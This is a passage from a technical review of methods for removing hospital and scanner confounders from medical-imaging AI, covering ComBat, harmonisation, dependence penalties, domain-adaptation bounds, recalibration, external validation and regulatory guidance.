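The difference in sensitivity between patients who fit the link and patients who did not was 0.94 after ordinary training, 0.99 with GroupDRO and 0.98 with Just Train Twice, compared with 0.13 for a network trained on clean images. The training set had fewer than 3,000 images, so at most about 150 of them broke the link. That may be too few for any method that relies on giving those images more weight.

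### ComBat

ComBat adjusts measurements instead of the training sample. Geneticists developed it to correct differences between laboratory batches, and brain researchers now apply it to measures such as the thickness of the cortex. It assumes that each measurement y from site s has the form

y = α + βx + γₛ + δₛε,

where α is the overall average, x stands for known facts about the patient, β is the effect of those facts, γₛ is the site's shift, δₛ is the site's spread and ε is the remaining variation. The corrected value is

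y* = (y − α − βx − γₛ) / δₛ + α + βx.

ComBat subtracts the part of each measurement that it predicts from the patient's characteristics, removes the site's shift γₛ, uses δₛ to rescale the rest to a common spread, and adds the predicted part back. Estimates of γₛ and δₛ are unreliable for a small site, so ComBat estimates them jointly across all measurements, a technique called empirical Bayes (*Spatially-informed Image Harmonization Results in Improved Scanner Effect Removal and Prediction*, 2026).

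It is hard to decide whether x should include the diagnosis. Suppose a disease thins a brain region from 2.5 to 2.3 mm, and hospital B's scanner reads 0.1 mm too high. If 90% of patients at hospital A and 10% at B have the disease, the average reading is 2.32 mm at A and 2.58 mm at B. If x leaves out the diagnosis, ComBat treats the whole 0.26 mm difference as a site effect and moves both averages to 2.45 mm.

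| Patients | True thickness | Recorded | After ComBat without the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, hospital A | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.43 |
| Healthy, hospital A | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.63 |
| Ill, hospital B | 2.30 | 2.40 | 2.27 |
| Healthy, hospital B | 2.50 | 2.60 | 2.47 |

After ComBat, most ill patients (2.43) look almost the same as most healthy ones (2.47). Among patients with the same diagnosis, ComBat has also replaced a scanner effect of 0.10 mm with one of 0.16 mm in the opposite direction. A marginal penalty causes the same loss.

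If x includes the diagnosis, ComBat compares ill patients with ill patients and healthy with healthy, and it finds the correct shift of 0.10 mm. But correcting a new patient's scan then requires that patient's diagnosis, which is what the model is supposed to predict. Rearranging the formula shows how the answer leaks into the data:

y* = (y − γₛ − α) / δₛ + α + (1 − 1/δₛ)βx.

When a site's spread differs from the common one, the last term makes the measurement depend slightly on the diagnosis. With δₛ = 1.25 and β = −0.2 mm, the values of ill patients, but not healthy ones, fall by an extra 0.04 mm. Each such shift gives little information about the diagnosis, but a classifier can combine thousands of them.

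Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines*, measured both problems. They selected patients so that the label depended strongly on the site, then predicted age, sex, and dementia or mild cognitive impairment from brain MRI, and death from sepsis from intensive-care blood tests. The leaky version of ComBat learned its parameters from the training data but used the test patients' true labels to correct their scans.

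| Task | No ComBat | ComBat without the label | ComBat with test labels (leaky) | PrettYharmonize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (average error, years) | 6.20 | 15.93 | 4.28 | 4.12 |
| Sex (AUC) | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Dementia or impairment (AUC) | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Death from sepsis (AUC) | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

Without the label, ComBat removed so much of the age signal that the model predicted roughly the average age for everyone. Many published studies have a second kind of leak because they fit ComBat to the whole dataset before splitting it. Doing that here gave scores similar to those of the leaky version in the table. When the researchers selected patients so that the label did not depend on the site, no version of ComBat improved on simply pooling the data.

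PrettYharmonize, their own remedy, corrects each test scan once for every possible label, as if that label were true, and runs a prediction model on each version. A second model, which has learned how predictions differ between right and wrong labels, combines these predictions into one answer. The method doesn't need the true labels of the test scans.

The test data in these experiments had the same link between site and label as the training data, so a method could also gain by using the site. The sites in the age task covered separate age ranges. Predicting each site's average age without using the scan would give an error of about 3.5 years, judging by the spread of ages at each site, which is better than any method in the table. Site alone would also reach an AUC of 0.91 for dementia and 0.97 for sepsis. The better evidence for PrettYharmonize comes from simulated data in which only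 site effects predicted the label. There, the accuracy of a random forest fell from 75–83% to 52–59%, where chance was 50%, as expected if the site effects are gone.

Nieto and colleagues also mention scanning the same volunteers, or a test object, at every site. Researchers can then estimate each site's shift and spread without using the diagnosis, but the extra scans are expensive and scanners drift over time.

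### Making the images look alike

ComBat works on lists of measurements, so it can't correct an image that a convolutional network will read. Image harmonisation changes the pixels themselves.

In pathology, the usual simpler remedy is stain normalisation. Classical methods such as Macenko's use a formula to map the colours of every slide to a standard colour space (*Beyond Morphology*, 2026). Newer ones train a network to repaint each slide in the style of a reference hospital. *SemaNorm* (2026) compared the two approaches by testing a tumour classifier on lymph-node slides from a hospital that had supplied no training slides. Accuracy was 78.1% without normalisation, 85.7% with Macenko's method and 91.6% with a learned method that also tries to preserve the shapes of cells. Colour is probably an easy case, because the stain recipe has little to do with whether a tumour is present.

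In MRI, researchers first used generative adversarial networks. One network redraws a scan from hospital A in the style of hospital B, and a second is trained to distinguish redrawn scans from B's real ones. This can go wrong when disease rates differ, as they do at A and B. The second network can identify redrawn scans by their signs of disease, and the first can avoid detection by erasing those signs. *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2025), a survey of the field, calls the problem fundamentally ill-posed when patients differ between sites.

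Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Multi-Site Multi-Sequence Brain MRI Harmonization Enriched by Biomedical Semantic Style*, try to preserve the anatomy with a diffusion model, which learns to reconstruct scans from noise. The model receives a map of the edges in the original scan, and its loss penalises any change to those edges. The first stage brings all scans to a common brightness and contrast, and the second adapts them to look like scans from one chosen hospital.

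They compared their method with six others on 757 scans of healthy people from 58 sites. To see what information remained, they passed the scans through an untrained network and fitted two simple models to its output, one to predict the site and the other to predict age.

| Method | Site accuracy (chance 1.7%) | Average error in age (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Original scans | 34.3% | 5.30 |
| CycleGAN | 42.5% | 6.63 |
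| Denoising diffusion model | 16.6% | 5.33 |
| Method of Wu and colleagues | 15.3% | 5.22 |

CycleGAN, an adversarial method, made the site easier to identify and age harder to predict. Two competing methods, StyleGAN and HACA3, also significantly worsened age predictions. Wu and colleagues' method removed more than half of the site signal without damaging the age signal, but its improvement in age prediction was not statistically significant. The site could still be identified at about nine times the chance rate. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested the method on patients with brain disease, so it's unclear whether it would preserve a tumour or a shrunken hippocampus.

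### Training on randomly varied images

Developers can also randomly vary how a scan looks each time the network sees it in training. Software changes the contrast, adds noise, blurs the scan to imitate a lower resolution, or adds the uneven brightness that MRI scanners produce. For pathology images, it changes the hue and saturation. The diagnosis stays the same, so the network should learn to ignore these properties. This technique, called domain randomisation, needs no site labels and no scans from the hospital where the model will be used. However, it covers only the differences that the developers chose to vary, so random contrast changes don't hide a metal marker in the corner of an X-ray.

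General-purpose augmentation is a weaker substitute. Boland and colleagues tried three methods that cut out, blend or swap parts of images, plus small rotations and flips. All four left a difference in sensitivity of 0.90 to 0.98 when tested against the noise shortcut described above. But the swapping method reduced the difference from 0.79 to 0.14 when the shortcut was a small square placed at a random position. None of the four varied the noise itself, so the experiment doesn't show how well randomising it would have worked.

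In an early study of three large chest X-ray collections, *Improve Model Generalization and Robustness to Dataset Bias with Bias-regularized Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2019) warned against blending scans from different hospitals. Training failed to converge properly when the collections differed strongly, and blending can destroy the fine details that a diagnosis depends on. They proposed shifting the network's internal features in the direction that most changes a hospital classifier's prediction, which simulates data from other hospitals for the network to train on.

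### Two other measures of dependence

The split-feature design can use measures of dependence other than mutual information. Distance correlation rests on a simple observation. If the disease part and the site part are dependent, scans that lie far apart in one part tend to lie far apart in the other. The calculation for a batch of N scans has three steps:

1. Measure the distance between every two scans in the disease part. From each distance, subtract the average of its row and the average of its column, and add the overall average. Call the result Aᵢⱼ.
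2. Do the same for the site part to get Bᵢⱼ.
3. Take the square root of the average of Aᵢⱼ × Bᵢⱼ over all pairs, which is the distance covariance, and scale it to lie between 0 and 1:

dCor(Z_d, Z_s) = dCov(Z_d, Z_s) / √(dCov(Z_d, Z_d) × dCov(Z_s, Z_s)).

Like mutual information, distance correlation is zero with unlimited data only if the two parts are independent. But it also has the weakness of a marginal penalty. For hospitals A and B, if the disease part contains only the real sign of disease and the site part contains only the hospital, their distance correlation is 0.48, so the penalty discourages the model from using the sign.

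Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two sets of points, a and b, to see whether they come from the same distribution. A kernel k(a,b) scores the similarity of two points, from 1 if they coincide to almost 0 if they are far apart. The measure is

MMD² = average k(a,a′) + average k(b,b′) − 2 × average k(a,b).

If the two sets have the same distribution, points are as similar across the sets as within them, and the measure is zero. A site penalty can use this measure to compare the features of patients from A with those of patients from B. A test of independence can use it to compare real pairs of disease and site parts with shuffled pairs, which MINE also compares.

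Müller and Berens did neither. Their penalty compares the distribution of the disease part with that of the site part, which doesn't measure whether the two are independent. If the site part were an exact copy of the disease part, the penalty would be at its minimum despite the strongest possible dependence, because the distributions would be identical. The penalty would also be large for two independent parts centred on different values. The poor results for MMD below are therefore little evidence about kernel tests of independence, which the benchmark didn't include.

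### The Müller and Berens benchmark

The tasks in the February 2026 benchmark are to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, to detect fluid around the lungs in CheXpert X-rays, and to detect drusen, deposits under the retina, in eye scans. As described earlier, the confounders are stroke thickness for the digits, the patient's sex for the X-rays, and an artificial filter for the eye scans, which removes a narrow band of fine detail to imitate a difference in equipment.

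The researchers trained networks on data with a 95% link between the disease and the confounder. They compared ten methods: ordinary training, rebalancing by oversampling, four penalties (gradient reversal, distance correlation, MINE and MMD), and each penalty combined with rebalancing. Every network reduced an image to four numbers, and the designs that split these numbers gave two to the disease and two to the confounder. The table shows the average AUC over five-fold cross-validation.

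| Method | Digits, balanced | Digits, inverted | X-rays, balanced | X-rays, inverted | Eye scans, balanced | Eye scans, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Gradient reversal | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Gradient reversal + rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
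| Distance correlation | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| MINE | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| MINE + rebalancing | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| MMD | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| MMD + rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

On the inverted X-rays, rebalancing, MINE, and distance correlation with rebalancing scored within one point of each other. Their scores varied by three to five points between folds, so this is a tie. The methods also tied on the digits. The two best penalties led clearly only on the eye scans, scoring 0.97 and 0.98 against 0.90 for rebalancing, which varied by nine points between folds.

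Rebalancing raised distance correlation's score on the inverted X-rays from 0.49 to 0.85. This fits the earlier argument that rebalancing removes the conflict between independence and an accurate diagnosis. MINE did well without rebalancing, and adding it did not improve the score.

The methods differ more in how much information about the confounder their features contain. The next table shows how often a nearest-neighbour probe recovered the confounder from the disease features (chance is 50%) and how long each method trained before converging.

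| Method | Probe: digits | Probe: X-rays | Probe: eye scans | Minutes: digits | Minutes: X-rays | Minutes: eye scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80% | 85% | 84% | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Rebalancing | 84% | 67% | 80% | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Gradient reversal | 59% | 69% | 76% | 10 | 19 | 11 |
| Gradient reversal + rebalancing | 55% | 61% | 65% | 3 | 8 | 12 |
| Distance correlation | 64% | 76% | 77% | 6 | 14 | 11 |
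| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 52% | 54% | 55% | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| MINE | 48% | 52% | 53% | 501 | 52 | 76 |
| MINE + rebalancing | 52% | 50% | 54% | 103 | 23 | 63 |
| MMD | 72% | 82% | 88% | 11 | 5 | 9 |
| MMD + rebalancing | 98% | 60% | 96% | 1 | 1 | 7 |

Rebalancing left the confounder easy to predict from the features, even though the diagnosis no longer relied on it much, so retraining the last layer later could bring the shortcut back. Distance correlation with rebalancing removed nearly as much of the confounder information as MINE in a fraction of the time, so it looks like the better choice. The MMD results fit the flaw described above. When MMD was combined with rebalancing, the probe predicted stroke thickness from the features meant to encode the digit with 98% accuracy.

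The benefit also depends on how strong the link is. Müller and Berens repeated the training with links of different strengths, up to 98%, and tested each model on a test set with the link inverted. On the digits, no method did much better than ordinary training until the link exceeded 85%, but at 98% the best methods gained 25 to 30 points of AUC. On the eye scans, gains began at about 90% and reached 40 to 50 points at 98%. On the X-rays, gains already appeared between 70% and 85%, but gradient reversal without rebalancing got worse above 90%. Developers may therefore gain little from any of these methods if the link in their data is mild.

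MINE had done better in a 2024 pilot by the same group. Müller and colleagues used the same digits and X-rays, again with a 95% link, but with a larger network for the X-rays. On the inverted X-rays, MINE reached an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.80 for rebalancing, 0.67 for gradient reversal and 0.53 for distance correlation. MINE's lead had shrunk from 0.08 to 0.01 by 2026, so the lead probably depends on the network and the training settings.

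Sex, stroke thickness and an artificial filter are poor stand-ins for a hospital. Each has two values and a known label, and the researchers controlled only one of them at a time. A pool of hospitals may have dozens of sites, some with few patients, and the sites differ in several ways at once. The filter comes closest to a scanner effect, but a real scanner changes more than one band of detail. The test images also came from the same collections as the training images.

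### Comparisons with site as the confounder

Perhaps the closest test of a mutual-information penalty against rebalancing is the MIMM-X brain experiment, where the cohort was one of two confounders and the two methods performed about equally. Other recent studies use scanners or hospitals as the confounder but test neither method.

Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, predicted the stage of liver scarring from 460 MRI examinations on three scanners. Cirrhosis, the most severe stage, accounted for 38%, 61% and 52% of the patients on each scanner, respectively. They trained on two scanners and tested on the third. They compared pairs of patients from the same scanner and measured how often the model ranked the two in the right order of severity, so recognising the scanner does not improve a model's score.

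| Method | Score (chance 0.5) | Difference from ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.646 | – |
| Gradient reversal against the scanner | 0.640 | −0.006 |
| Random contrast, uneven brightness, blur and noise | 0.609 | −0.037 |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The team also applied ComBat to hand-designed measurements of the liver's shape and texture. A simple classifier on the corrected measurements scored 0.643, about the same as the deep network, but the researchers chose this combination after seeing results for each scanner. ComBat did not remove all information about the scanner either. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, still identified the scanner with an AUC of 0.999. Rahbar's linear probe, by contrast, found nothing after ComBat, and this difference supports the advice to try several kinds of probe.

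These results don't rule out a useful penalty, because the team tried only one strength (λ = 0.1) and the link between scanner and stage was mild. The Müller and Berens benchmark also showed little gain when such links were mild.

In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) built training sets in which they varied the correlation between hospital and diagnosis from 0 to 1. (For hospitals A and B it is 0.8.) The slides showed skin, breast and lung tissue and came from four datasets, each with two hospitals. In the test slides, hospital and diagnosis were uncorrelated. Six pathology foundation models supplied the features, and two types of classifier combined them into a diagnosis for each slide.

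Accuracy fell as the link between hospital and diagnosis grew stronger, so the hospital information in the features did affect the diagnosis. ComBat lowered the average accuracy across link strengths in 34 of the 48 combinations of foundation model, classifier and dataset. Overall, it lowered accuracy by 0.63 percentage points, with individual results ranging from a gain of 7.8 points on one lymph-node dataset to a loss of 8.5 on one breast cancer dataset. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes a similar result by Kömen and others, who evaluated 20 foundation models and found that stain normalisation and ComBat-style batch correction together did not eliminate the drop in performance between medical centres.

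In a second experiment, on 25,853 patches of lymph-node tissue from four hospitals, Pritha and colleagues found that making the hospital harder to identify did not improve tumour detection. They gave each feature the same average and spread at every hospital. Their linear probe then identified the hospital no better than a probe given no features. But the AUC for finding tumours at a hospital left out of training fell from 0.977 to 0.929 with Phikon, a foundation model for pathology, and from 0.957 to 0.925 with its successor. With DINOv2, which was trained on everyday photographs, it stayed at about 0.87.

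## Will the model hold up at a hospital that supplied no training data?

A site penalty doesn't guarantee that a model will work at a hospital that supplied no training scans. In I(Z;S), the site S can only be one of the training sites, so a penalty of zero means the features follow the same distribution at those sites. The penalty doesn't constrain the features the network computes from another hospital's scans. The model may still work there, depending on how the new hospital differs from the training sites and how the network learned to ignore the differences among them.

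### What the network learns to ignore

Suppose a network measures the brightness of a patch of lung and of the shoulder in each chest X-ray. At hospital A, the lung patch measures 40 in healthy patients and 50 in ill ones, and the shoulder always measures 30. Hospital B's scanner adds 10 to everything. If the network subtracts the shoulder from the lung, it gets 10 for every healthy patient and 20 for every ill one at both hospitals. If the two hospitals also have the same disease rate, this feature carries no information about the hospital, and a threshold of 15 gives the right diagnosis every time.

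The table shows what the same feature does on two new scanners.

| New scanner | Healthy (lung, shoulder) | Ill (lung, shoulder) | Feature, healthy / ill | Diagnosis with a threshold of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 50 to everything | 90, 80 | 100, 80 | 10 / 20 | All correct |
| Doubles every value | 80, 60 | 100, 60 | 20 / 40 | Every healthy patient classified as ill |

Images from hospitals A and B differ by an added amount, so the network learned to ignore added amounts. Its training included no changes in contrast, so it was not trained to ignore them.

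The network could also have learned a narrower rule that leaves the lung value alone if the shoulder measures 30 and subtracts 10 if it measures 40. At A and B, this rule gives the same results as the subtraction, so the penalty and the diagnosis error are the same for both. But on a scanner that adds 5, the shoulder measures 35, and the training data do not determine what the network does there, even though this offset lies between those at A and B.

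Invariance extends to a new scanner only if that scanner differs from the training scanners in the ways they differ from one another, and if the network learned one general correction instead of a separate one for each site. Training on more sites makes both conditions more likely to hold, but you can't tell from the penalty's final value whether either does. In the brain-age experiments of Dinsdale and colleagues, unlearning the scanner clearly helped on one of the three unseen datasets and made almost no difference on the other two.

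### An upper limit on the error

The theorem behind adversarial training gives a more exact account of what has to go right. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied a classifier that learns from labelled data in one place and then makes predictions in another. Leaving out a term for the limited number of scans, they proved that

error at the new hospital ≤ error at the training hospitals + ½d + J.

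Here d is a measure of how different the two sets of scans look to a classifier. J is the joint error: the error at the training hospitals plus the error at the new one, for the single rule that makes this sum smallest. (Ben-David and colleagues write it as λ, which stands for the penalty's weight here.)

The proof compares the model with that best joint rule:

1. The model's error at the new hospital is at most the joint rule's error there plus the rate at which the model and the joint rule disagree there.
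2. That rate of disagreement is at most ½d higher than at the training hospitals, because d is defined as twice the largest such difference for any two rules.
3. At the training hospitals, the model and the joint rule can disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree no more often than the sum of their error rates.

Developers can estimate d by training a classifier to tell the new hospital's scans from the training scans. If its accuracy on a balanced set is a, then ½d is about 2a − 1, which is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect classifier. An accuracy of 85% gives 0.7, so a model with a 10% error rate at the training hospitals could be wrong for up to 80% of patients at the new one, even if J is zero. Most models do far better than this worst case. The estimate of d can be too low if the classifier, like a linear probe, is too simple to detect every pattern of disagreement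 between two diagnosis rules.

A site penalty reduces the differences among the training hospitals, but d in this bound measures the difference between them and the new one. To reduce d, developers need scans from the new hospital during training, though not the diagnoses. Ganin and colleagues designed gradient reversal for this situation. Estimating J, however, requires those diagnoses.

### Matched features with the wrong meaning

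J depends on the features as well as the data, so training can increase it. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) showed this with a small example, adapted here to hospitals. A measurement x is spread evenly from −1 to 0 at the training hospital and from 1 to 2 at the new one. Patients are ill if x is above −0.5 at the training hospital or below 1.5 at the new one. The rule "ill if x is between −0.5 and 1.5" is right for everyone at both hospitals, so J is zero.

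Suppose the network adds 1 to x at the training hospital and subtracts 1 at the new one. The feature then runs from 0 to 1 at both, so no classifier can tell the hospitals apart and d is zero. But the ill patients are those above 0.5 at the training hospital and those below 0.5 at the new one. Any prediction for a given value is therefore wrong at exactly one of the two hospitals, so the two error rates always add up to 1. A model that is perfect on its training data misdiagnoses every patient at the new hospital.

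Matching the features lowered ½d from 1 to 0 but raised J from 0 to 1. This moved the risk from ½d, which developers can measure without diagnoses, to J, which they can't.

Something similar could happen with Mount Sinai's Fujifilm X-rays, which the hospital's archive stored with inverted colours. A network could match their overall spread of brightness to that of ordinary X-rays without undoing the inversion, and would then mistake air for dense tissue.

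Zhao and colleagues also proved a version of the bound that replaces J with the average disagreement between the true labelling rules at the two hospitals. This term is zero if the same features mean the same probability of disease at both, and differences in labelling make it larger. *A Systematic Review of Cross-Population Shifts in Medical Imaging Analysis* (Musa, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) lists differing diagnostic criteria, disease definitions and annotation practices as problems that aligning features cannot fix. A conditional penalty would detect the reversed feature in the example, since it compares ill patients with ill patients, but it needs diagnoses from the new hospital.

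Unequal disease rates cause harm here too, because a model with matched features classifies the same share of patients as ill at both hospitals. If it classifies half of them as ill but only 5% of the new hospital's patients are, it will give false alarms for at least 45 of every 100 patients there.

Zhao and colleagues tested a related prediction on three collections of digit images in which the digits occur with different frequencies. They trained networks with gradient reversal on labelled images from one collection and unlabelled images from another. In all four pairings, accuracy on the unlabelled collection rose for fewer than 10 iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the labelled training images kept rising. A developer who adapts a model to a new hospital without having diagnoses from that hospital has no direct way to see when to stop training.

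### Chest X-rays: less site information, no better transfer

Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026), in *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer*, measured how much site information a network's features contained and how accurate the network was on other datasets. They took a small network trained on everyday photographs and continued its training on X-rays from the NIH and Stanford's CheXpert dataset, using contrastive pretraining, which needs no diagnoses. In this method, each X-ray is randomly cropped and rotated to make two versions, and the network learns to give them similar features while keeping the features of different X-rays apart. The researchers also trained a second version of the network with an added site classifier and gradient reversal.

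They then froze the network and trained a single linear layer to detect pneumonia, using 26,454 NIH images, of which only 240 were positive. The table gives averages over three training runs with different random seeds, and the standard deviation follows each AUC.

| | Contrastive pretraining | With the site adversary added |
|---|---|---|
| Site probe on the features (chance 50%) | 98.9% | 85.0% |
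| AUC, held-out NIH images (27 cases) | 0.622 ± 0.041 | 0.592 ± 0.015 |
| AUC, RSNA images | 0.780 ± 0.020 | 0.724 ± 0.096 |
| AUC, CheXpert images (8 cases) | 0.731 ± 0.055 | 0.800 ± 0.040 |

The main test used images from a pneumonia-detection challenge run by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Without contrastive pretraining, the original network reached an AUC of 0.674 on these images, so the gain came from pretraining on X-rays from two hospitals. The adversary reduced the site information in the features, but at least 0.39 of the original 1 bit remained, and the average AUC fell by 0.056.

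With three runs, that drop is about one standard error, so it is weak evidence that the adversary does harm. The almost fivefold increase in spread is more concerning, because a hospital would receive one trained model, and its quality would depend heavily on the random seed. Bouaziz and Chebouba suggest that reducing the site signal may conflict with keeping the signal that predicts disease. The gain on CheXpert is based on eight pneumonia cases, and they call it a weak signal.

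The experiment may not test an unseen hospital. Bouaziz and Chebouba describe the RSNA set as compiled from several institutions, but the title of the paper they cite for it describes expert annotations added to the NIH's own X-rays. If the RSNA images are NIH X-rays, the main change between training and test was in the labels, not the hospital. That might also explain why the models scored higher on the RSNA set than on held-out NIH images. Bouaziz and Chebouba also chose the adversary's weight partly by its results on validation data from the target dataset, which a developer would not have for a new hospital.

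Bouaziz and Chebouba also ran a leave-one-site-out test, holding out each of the three datasets in turn. They pretrained the network on the other two and trained the pneumonia layer on labels from one of those two. Multi-site pretraining raised the AUC at the held-out site by about 0.095. The adversary helped in some cases but not reliably. They give no figures for each site, which would matter because, if the RSNA images do come from the NIH, only the CheXpert images came from a new hospital.

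### The same test, a different disease rate

AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it does not measure errors in the predicted risks. These errors can occur even when the features behave identically at every hospital. Suppose a model has 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity everywhere. The table shows its results for 2,000 patients at each of two hospitals.

| Disease rate | Ill patients classified as ill | Healthy patients classified as ill | Share of positive results that are right |
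|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 850 of 1,000 | 150 of 1,000 | 85% |
| 5% | 85 of 100 | 285 of 1,900 | 23% |

A model trained at the first hospital learns that a positive result means an 85% risk. At the second hospital it still outputs 85%, but the true risk is 23%. No site penalty corrects this, because the features of patients with the same diagnosis already have the same distribution at both hospitals. The error comes from the disease rate that the last layer learned.

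If only the disease rate has changed, a simple formula corrects the risk:

new odds = old odds × (odds of disease at the new hospital / odds of disease in the training data).

A risk of 85% is odds of 5.67 to 1. The odds of disease are 1 to 1 in the training data and 0.053 to 1 at the new hospital, so the corrected odds are 5.67 × 0.053 = 0.30 to 1, or a risk of 23%. For a negative result, the same correction lowers the risk from 15% to 0.9%.

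The correction needs a good estimate of the local disease rate. If 10 of 200 local patients have the disease, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2.5% to 9%, so the risk of disease after a positive result could be from 13% to 36%.

When the new hospital's patients or scanners also change how the disease looks, developers can recalibrate the model on local patients with confirmed diagnoses. A common method fits two numbers, a and b, in

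log(new odds) = a + b × log(old odds).

A change in disease rate alone shifts the intercept a and leaves the slope b at 1. If the model is overconfident at the new hospital, perhaps because a scanner blurs the signs the model relies on, b falls below 1 and pulls the predictions towards the average. As long as b is positive, recalibration keeps the patients in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. Recalibration therefore can't correct a ranking that a shortcut got wrong, though it can make the shortcut's predictions less extreme.

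Disease rates and scanners also change after a model is in use, so the hospital has to keep checking the model's performance. The simplest quantity to monitor is the share of patients the model classifies as ill, which requires no confirmed diagnoses. At the second hospital, this share should be 18.5%. A rise to 30% could mean that the disease rate has climbed from 5% to 21%, or that a software update has cut the specificity from 85% to 73%. The hospital needs a sample of confirmed diagnoses to tell which has happened.

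### How much accuracy models lose elsewhere

External validation means testing a model on patients from a place that took no part in its development. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, searched for studies of diagnostic AI that reported both an internal and an external test. They excluded 211 of 318 records at the first screening for having no external validation. The six studies that met all their criteria covered CT and MRI.

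Among the four studies that reported both internal and external AUCs, the median drop was about 0.03, but other measures can fall further. A neck fracture detector tested by Harper and others had similar sensitivity internally (85%) and externally (86%), but its specificity fell from 94% to 70% in a group of older trauma patients. If 5% of patients had a fracture, the share of positive results that were correct would fall from 43% to 13%. The external test included only 50 patients without a fracture, so the true specificity could be anywhere from about 56% to 81%.

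The review is small and has some errors. For example, it reports consistently lower performance on external data, but its own table shows specificity rising in two of the six studies. Suleman and colleagues also cite an earlier review of 86 algorithms, in which 81% did worse on external data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10 of AUC.

Musa and colleagues found larger losses, of 10% to 25%, in 50 studies of models tested on unseen populations. They included only studies that set out to address differences between populations, which may have skewed the sample towards large losses. The remedies in those studies produced modest gains of 5% to 15%, without support from external validation. Few studies used a standard external test set, so their results are hard to compare.

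Training on more hospitals seems to help. In the six-study review, models trained on data from several centres tended to lose less performance, though the comparison is informal. Suleman and colleagues also cite a study of 610,000 chest X-rays from five institutions, in which jointly trained models did better on external data than models trained at one institution. The pneumonia detector of Zech and colleagues showed the same pattern in Indiana.

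### Leaving one site out

Developers without data from an external hospital can simulate one with their own sites. In leave-one-site-out testing, they train a model on every site but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat until they have tested on every site. The stricter cross-validation of Howard and colleagues leaves out a group of hospitals at a time.

Several details affect whether the result is trustworthy:

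- **Scoring.** The AUC should come from each site separately. Pooling predictions from all the sites would again reward a model for ranking one hospital's patients above another's.
- **The worst site.** An average can hide a failure, so developers need to report the results for every site. A single site's result can be very imprecise, however. The Parkinson's data of Souza and colleagues had about 21 patients and 25 healthy people per centre, and an AUC of 0.75 measured on so few people is uncertain by about 0.14 either way.
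- **Everything learned from data.** The left-out site must also play no part in harmonisation, pretraining or the choice of λ.

As described earlier, validation scans from the same pool as the training scans favour too weak a penalty. Developers can avoid this by picking the λ that works best at a site the network did not train on. They then need another site for the final test and at least two more for training, because the penalty has no effect when all the training scans come from one site. The full procedure therefore needs at least four sites.

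Leave-one-site-out testing can still overestimate how well a model will perform at a new hospital. Sites in one research project often share a protocol and recruitment rules, so the left-out site resembles the others more than an ordinary hospital would. The test also evaluates models that were each trained without one site, whereas the final model is usually trained on all of them.

### What regulators ask for

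In the United States, the most relevant document is the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a non-binding draft guidance on what companies should submit when they seek permission to sell a device that uses AI. Taylor reported in October 2026 that finalising it was among the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months (*FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

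In the draft, FDA warns that models can learn features unique to particular scanners or clinical sites that have little to do with the patient's condition. One of its examples is a dataset in which all the diseased cases were imaged with the same instrument, much like the early COVID-19 collections. It also points out that such cues are especially hard to find if the validation data contain them too. The main recommendations on site are:

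- Test data should generally come from different sites than the development data.
- Companies should keep the test data away from the people developing the model.
- At least three geographically diverse US clinical sites may be appropriate for validation.
- Companies should report results separately by clinical site and by equipment, as well as by sex, age, race and ethnicity.

Three sites are a small sample. If a model would fail badly at one hospital in five, there is a 51% chance that three hospitals chosen at random would include none where it fails. With ten hospitals, the chance is 11%.

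FDA asks companies to describe their loss functions and regularisation techniques, which would include a site penalty, but doesn't recommend any particular training method. A company that used a penalty would still have to show that the model works at other sites. According to MedTech Dive, the agency also recommends a plan for monitoring performance after a device goes on sale, because changes in patients or disease patterns can affect a model. FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans that set out in advance how a company would retrain or recalibrate a model if monitoring led it to do so.

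The European Union's 2024 AI Act also regulates data and performance rather than training methods. It treats AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs an outside body's approval. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be sufficiently representative and to reflect the geographical and other particular features of the setting where the system will be used, but it sets no minimum number of hospitals. The adopted text applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a later date.

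## Does removing site information make a model fairer to patients?

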